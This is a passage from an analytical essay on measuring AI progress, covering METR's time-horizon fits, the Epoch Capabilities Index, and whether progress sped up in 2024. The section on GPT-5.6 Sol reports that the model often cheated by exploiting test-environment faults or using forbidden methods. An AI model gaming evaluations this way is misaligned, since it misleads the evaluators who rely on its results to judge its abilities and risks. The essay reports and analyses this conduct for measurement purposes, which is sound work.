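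The present curve can't be used to measure horizons at success rates as high as 99 percent. The formula would put the 99 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 20 seconds, but that figure comes almost entirely from the curve's assumed shape. METR estimates that a real measurement would need about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2 percent of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model's 99 percent horizon would be measured as zero.

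Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found similar values for mathematics, but values 40 to 100 times lower for operating a computer by sight, partly because models perceive screens badly. According to the January note, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers, because its tasks are contrived and METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR has conceded much of the criticism of its tasks. They involve no colleagues or competitors, rarely penalize mistakes, and have answers that a program can check.

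Errors in the human times affect individual horizons more than the trend. If METR's contractors were twice as slow as typical professionals, every task length and every horizon would be twice too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error in only the long tasks would change the doubling time. METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Suppose those estimates are twice too long and the shorter times are right. Then the horizon grew by 6.7 doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, not 7.7, and the doubling time was about 15 percent longer than it seemed, but growth was still fast.

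### The same attempts with different horizons

METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting on 3 March 2026, which lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent without any new attempts at the tasks. The old method had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow.

A shallow curve lengthens a strong model's horizon because most tasks in the suite are shorter than that horizon. Suppose a model succeeds on 80 percent of one-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.6, its success rate falls to 50 percent at 10.1 hours. With a slightly steeper slope of 0.7, it does so at 7.2 hours. Older models had shorter horizons, which fell in the middle of the suite's range, so the correction affected their 50 percent horizons less.

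A model's 50 percent horizon can fall when it passes more tasks. When METR edited the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent horizon almost doubled. Opus 4.6 had failed a few very easy tasks, and the original fit needed a shallow slope to accommodate those failures. Without them, the curve became steeper and crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length. A plain weighted average with positive weights cannot fall when a model passes more tasks.

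The table shows what other defensible choices would have done to the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, using its actual results.

| Choice | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's published method | 11 h 59 min |
| The same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| A correction for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 h 20 min |

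The shared slope in the second row predicted results on left-out families of tasks better than any other method METR tried. The correction in the third row is much less certain. METR estimates that 80 percent of its guesses at task length are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks listed as longest are likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated, which would make the best models' horizons too long, but METR can't rule out that the effect is zero.

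The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from excluding RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100 percent of attempts and Opus 4.5 in 0 to 50 percent. Opus 4.6's horizon more likely gained hours because a handful of tasks happened to suit the model than because of contamination. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other problems of this type.

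All of these values fall within METR's 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes Cotra's colleague David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Still, most of the alternatives METR tried shortened the 50 percent horizons of recent models, so the published values are probably somewhat too long.

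Changing the tasks affects the estimated time horizon at least as much as changing the fitted curve. When METR expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR had also changed its testing software, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

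In June 2026, METR ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the suite and got three very different results. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbade. METR (2026) detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
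| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the choice of rule can change the estimate by as much as a year and a half of AI progress would. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

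Each of the three rules can bias the estimate. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Counting it as failure is reasonable for someone who needs the work done properly, but the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the attempts out may remove mostly tasks that the model would have failed, since a model may well cheat more on tasks it finds hard. It also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. The real horizon may therefore lie between 11 and 71 hours, before accounting for sampling error.

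METR does not consider any of the three values robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had supplied, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. That is a sensible way to judge the model's risks, but it adds no evidence about the trend.

### Running out of long tasks

Even without cheating, the suite can no longer measure the best models well. The Decoder reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. METR therefore warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable, and it reported the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview only as at least 16 hours. METR had already described the suite as nearly saturated in its progress report for February (METR, 2026).

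A time horizon has no maximum, so when models pass nearly all the tasks, the estimates keep rising and their confidence intervals become very wide. If a model passed every task, no finite horizon would fit its results, just as no finite Elo rating fits a chess engine that never loses.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update whose title states that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information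 that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months.

In January, Cotra expected the longest horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours, about a working week. But her forecast was for the old task suite, and revising the suite that month changed GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent. The accuracy of the new horizon also depends on METR's estimates of how long the longest tasks take.

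The update also included open-ended work that needs judgement. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit METR's warning that its original tasks were cleaner than most real work. Open-ended work also needs human judges, whereas the original tasks were mostly scored automatically.

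Figures from inside OpenAI suggest how large the difference between clean tasks and real work may be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If the two groups stand for tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's curve gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The calculation is rough because a curve with two parameters always fits two points, and OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times. But 2.2 hours is far less than a working week. The growth rate, one doubling in about five months, is much closer to METR's.

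In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice, and that the overstatement is growing. He is probably right that the chart overstates this badly, at least for anyone who reads the horizon as the length of job a model can take over. His evidence that the overstatement is growing is weaker. It relies partly on the 80 percent horizon between June and October, but that period is short and the 80 percent horizon depends heavily on the slope of the curve.

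## Did AI progress speed up in 2024? The same question put to both kinds of measure

People cite both METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index as evidence that AI progress sped up in 2024, but nobody knows whether equal increases on either measure represent equal increases in ability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, an 85 percent increase in pace that is rounded to 90 in the headline figure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for the time horizon on both the old task suite and the one METR introduced in January.

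| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not test models from before 2023 on the new suite, so the 196-day figure in its column partly relies on old results. The rows also overlap, since the full series includes the fast growth since 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* compares the two periods separately and estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and now grow about tenfold, or doubling times of roughly 230 and 110 days.

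The trend also depends somewhat on the mix of tasks, as METR accepts. Changing the task suite cut the doubling times since 2023 and since 2024 by about a fifth each. Adding newer models later made little difference to the doubling time since 2023. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* lists it as about 129 days in METR's fit with models up to April 2026.

### Finding a bend in a line

Epoch AI used only the 17 models that had the highest score when they came out, and fitted

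index = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

where t is time and T is the date of the bend. The slope is b before T and b + c after it. The software tried 5,000 dates for T and kept the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024.

A line that may bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit proves little by itself. Epoch AI therefore used the Akaike information criterion, which, apart from a constant, is

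AIC = n × ln(sum of squared errors) + 2k

for n models and k fitted values. Lower is better. The bent line has four fitted values and the straight line two, but the bend reduces the squared errors by about 42 percent, so the bent line still wins by 43.6 to 48.8. Epoch AI converts this difference into an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favour of the bend. With only 17 models, the usual correction for small samples would reduce the ratio to 4 or less.

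Epoch AI also repeated the analysis on 2,000 random resamples of the leading models, and the bent line had the better AIC in 90 percent of them. The size and date of the bend are much less certain. The 90 percent range is 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two slopes and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

In the 2025 paper behind the index, Epoch AI tested its method on simulated scores, for which it knew the right answer. When all the simulated models began to improve twice as fast, the method detected the change within two to three months at a moderate level of noise. Raising the noise from half the moderate level to four times the moderate level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the speed-up had little effect on detection time.

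The method also raised false alarms in an average of 38 percent of simulations without a speed-up, with rates from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the series. At the average rate, an alarm would raise the probability of a speed-up from 50 percent to only about 72 percent (1/1.38), even if the method caught every real one. Epoch AI recommends treating an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence.

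On real scores, the paper's method also put the bend in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. This was just below the paper's threshold of 2 for a detection.

Another limit of the simulations is that their benchmarks got harder at a constant rate, so they don't show what the method would do if the real benchmarks changed in kind at the same time as the models did.

### A speed-up or a slow year

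Epoch AI's formula allows only one bend. Epoch AI calls this a simple case and notes that a real speed-up might be more gradual. The scores also fit a different pattern that the formula can't represent. The table lists four models that led the index when they came out, with the scores Epoch AI used.

| Model | Release | Index | Points a year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLaM | December 2021 | 109.0 | |
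| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 13.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 15.9 |

On this reading, progress was fast until GPT-4, almost stopped for a year, and then became fast again. METR's new suite shows the same pause. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the November 2023 version had a time horizon of 3.6 minutes.

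The first row is weak evidence because few benchmarks exist for such old models. GLaM's 90 percent interval runs from 89 to 116. At the upper end, the rate before GPT-4 would have been about 8 points a year, which is what Epoch AI's bent line gives for the whole period before April 2024. But the difference matters for forecasting. If 2024 brought a lasting change, the older data are little help in predicting future progress. If 2023 was an unusually slow year, perhaps because GPT-4 was so advanced for its time, the older data are still useful and another slow year could follow.

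### The case for a real change

If progress did speed up, the obvious cause is reasoning models. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: the general index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well they predicted the next six months, which is a stricter test than fitting past data.

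Progress sped up on the first three measures. Two straight lines fitted these best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought an immediate jump, and progress was two to three times as fast afterwards. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the data don't determine the exact shape. Progress on WeirdML didn't speed up, and a single straight line fitted it best.

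Agreement among the three measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because the general index includes some of the same mathematics tests, as well as WeirdML. Only METR's results come from a separate set of tasks, and even those cover many of the same models.

Reasoning models could still explain the bend in April, even though it came five months before the first of them, because a sudden jump at their release would make a fitted bend appear too early. Epoch AI, in a later analysis with data to September 2026, found a rise of 14 points a year for leading reasoning models and 6 for leading non-reasoning ones. On 12 September 2024 the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other. A formula that allows a bend but no jump can reach that height only by rising earlier, and the two lines cross in February 2024 when extended backwards.

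Reasoning models can't be the whole explanation, though. The best score by a non-reasoning model rose only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, then 11 points in the following year. Progress among non-reasoning models therefore also sped up, or at least recovered from the slow year.

*METR time horizons now 10x/year* links the fast growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Developers could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, so the post predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share. This prediction may also help to test the cause. The index hasn't slowed yet. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 in September 2026 was within a point of the line that Epoch AI had fitted to reasoning models released up to June.

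### How a change in the tests could look like faster progress

Lewis, who doubts that either scale has equal intervals, thinks the tests may explain much of the bend. He first notes, about the Epoch index, that many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are what reasoning models do best.

Suppose that reasoning and all other skills each improve by 8 points a year until 2024. Developers then shift their effort to reasoning, which improves by 15 points a year while everything else improves by 1. The average of the two still rises by 8 points a year. But if nearly all the new tests measure reasoning, an index that relies on them will rise by nearly 15 points a year.

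The fitted slopes are weak evidence that something like this happened. If reasoning models beat older models by an unusually wide margin on reasoning tests, a formula with one ability per model can fit that margin with higher abilities for the new models, steeper slopes for the new tests, or, most probably, some of both. Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty that pulls all the slopes together.

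A benchmark can also have a steeper slope because its tasks are all about equally hard. Steeper slopes don't distort the index by themselves, because the formula adjusts for them as long as every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. So the slopes are consistent with Lewis's account but are not strong evidence for it.

Lewis makes a parallel argument about METR's suite, which combines the 66 very short tasks of SWAA with the longer tasks of HCAST. Many long tasks are chains of short steps, so small differences in the success rate per step become large differences over the whole task. If a model's success rate per step rises from 90 to 95 percent, its odds of completing one step roughly double, but its odds of completing 20 in a row roughly quadruple, as the chance of doing so rises from 12 to 36 percent. Models that improve steadily could therefore gain points slowly while they are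 mastering the short tasks and faster once they reach the long ones. Lewis found that the share of tasks completed begins to rise faster at about 25 percent, which is where SWAA ends and HCAST begins.

If he is right on both points, the index and the time horizon are not independent evidence that progress sped up. At about the time reasoning models arrived, both measures would have switched to reasoning tasks that distinguish more sharply between stronger and weaker models, and both would show the same false acceleration.

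Lewis also thinks the cross-checks loosely fit his account. WeirdML, a single test with a gentle slope throughout, has no bend. The mathematics index includes one older test with a gentler slope, and the bend in that index looks smaller than the one in the general index. He admits that he may be seeing what he wants to see there, and that the evidence is far from conclusive.

### Checking the dates

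The chain argument alone doesn't explain a bend. If a model's error rate per step halves every year, the number of steps it can complete in a row with a 50% success rate roughly doubles every year, which is a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart. The line would bend only if the short tasks followed a different rule, which they might if each is a single action whose difficulty has little to do with how many seconds it takes a person.

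The timing is a bigger problem. Epoch AI reproduces METR's results on the old suite, including each model's average score, and dates the change in slope of METR's trend to October 2024.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Average score | Points a year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 16% | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 36% | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | 30 minutes | 53% | 11 |
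| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 75% | 20 |

GPT-4 was well past the 25 percent mark in March 2023. The join between SWAA and HCAST could explain why progress was faster after GPT-4 than before it, but the larger change came more than a year later, when the leading models were progressing on HCAST tasks. On the new suite, GPT-4's horizon is 3.5 minutes, which is also far longer than the 30 seconds that people need at most for a SWAA task. The join could still have some effect, because METR fits each model's curve to short and long tasks together, and tasks within HCAST may also differ in slope.

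Lewis has one more piece of evidence for different slopes, the odd result that Claude Opus 4.6 gets a shorter 50 percent horizon if its failures on short tasks are counted as successes. If short tasks discriminate less, a single curve fitted to the whole suite has a slope between the two, and removing the failures brings it closer to the steeper one. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives another possible explanation. Models, like people, occasionally fail even trivial tasks, and the curve makes almost no allowance for this. METR tried multiplying every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that the predicted chance of failure is never below 0.5 percent. These occasional failures would explain the odd result without any difference between SWAA and HCAST.

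Lewis's explanation therefore looks weaker for METR than for the index. His account of the index is also closer to Epoch AI's than it first appears. In the example with two skills, progress in reasoning did speed up, and the error was to call this faster progress in general. Epoch AI also warns that its three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers easily and reinforcement learning works well, and that other abilities may not have sped up.

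### What results settled by the world can add

A test with fixed tasks and an outside judge would avoid the problem of changing benchmarks. WeirdML comes close, since it runs the models' code and measures how accurate the results are. Its steady trend is the best evidence against a general speed-up, but Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change in slope reliably. WeirdML also allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. The steady trend could therefore mean that progress sped up only in other kinds of work, that the speed-up in the other measures is an artefact, or that WeirdML's slope changed too little to show in so little data.

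The rules of chess haven't changed, and engines of fixed strength can anchor the ratings. On the chess table described earlier, the leader in November 2026 was rated 600 points above GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, from September 2023, but two models aren't enough to tell when the gain happened. Chess is also a poor proxy for general ability, so a faster rise in chess ratings might only reflect when developers began to train for chess.

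Codeforces, a website that holds programming contests, would be a better source. It sets new problems for each contest, runs the contestants' programs against tests, and rates entrants against thousands of human programmers. A useful series would need models from before and after 2024 to enter under the same conditions, because a model that writes a thousand programs and submits the best one will get a higher rating than the same model with a single try. Even then, contest programming is the kind of work that reasoning models were built for, so a bend in the ratings would show that the change in reasoning was real but not that other abilities changed too.

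Forecasting covers a wider range of knowledge, but the Metaculus comparison between bots and professionals begins in the third quarter of 2024, after the supposed bend. Researchers could ask a model from 2023 to forecast today's questions, but they would have to give every model the same news articles. Otherwise the older model's score would reflect its lack of information about the past three years as well as its judgement.

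Even with outside adjudication, whether progress on software tasks sped up can depend on the scale used. Claude 2 solved 2 percent of SWE-bench in 2023, and could have solved at most 9 percent of SWE-bench Verified. The best models solved 40 to 52 percent of the Verified set in early 2025 and 80.9 percent a year later. In percentage points, progress sped up from roughly 25 a year to 35. In log odds, the unit in which the index's S-curve treats gains as equal, it went from somewhere between 1.3 and 2.3 a year to about 1.6, which could be a speed-up or a slowdown. Because the first interval runs from 2023 to 2025, we also can't tell from these scores whether the rate changed in 2024.

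### A test that could separate the explanations

Researchers could run old and new models on one fixed set of private tasks, using the same harness and scoring the results with a program. The tasks' slopes should be similar at every level of difficulty. Yearly gains in log odds should be larger after 2024 if progress really sped up, and steady if the apparent speedup came from changes in the tests.

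Using two such sets, one for reasoning and one for skills that developers have trained less heavily, would also show how general any speed-up was. If developers only shifted their effort, as in the example with two skills, progress should speed up on the first set and slow down on the second.

The sets would have to cover a very wide range of difficulty. If a set has a difficulty of 140 on the Epoch index and the gentle slope of WeirdML, GPT-4 should score about 25 percent and Gemini 3 Pro about 75 percent. With ARC-AGI's steeper slope, they would score 5 and 95 percent, and most tasks would provide no information about either model. With the gentler slope, an increase from 8 to 15 index points a year would raise the yearly gain in log odds from 0.64 to 1.2. With 400 independent tasks and three models released a year apart, the difference between the two gains would have a standard error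 of about 0.25, so the change would be just large enough to detect.

METR already has the data for a rough version. It could refit the trend using only HCAST tasks and only models since GPT-4, which would remove the join between short and long tasks. The early models fail most HCAST tasks, so their horizons would be imprecise.

A fuller test gets harder to run each year because companies withdraw old models. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January, partly because some of the others were no longer available.
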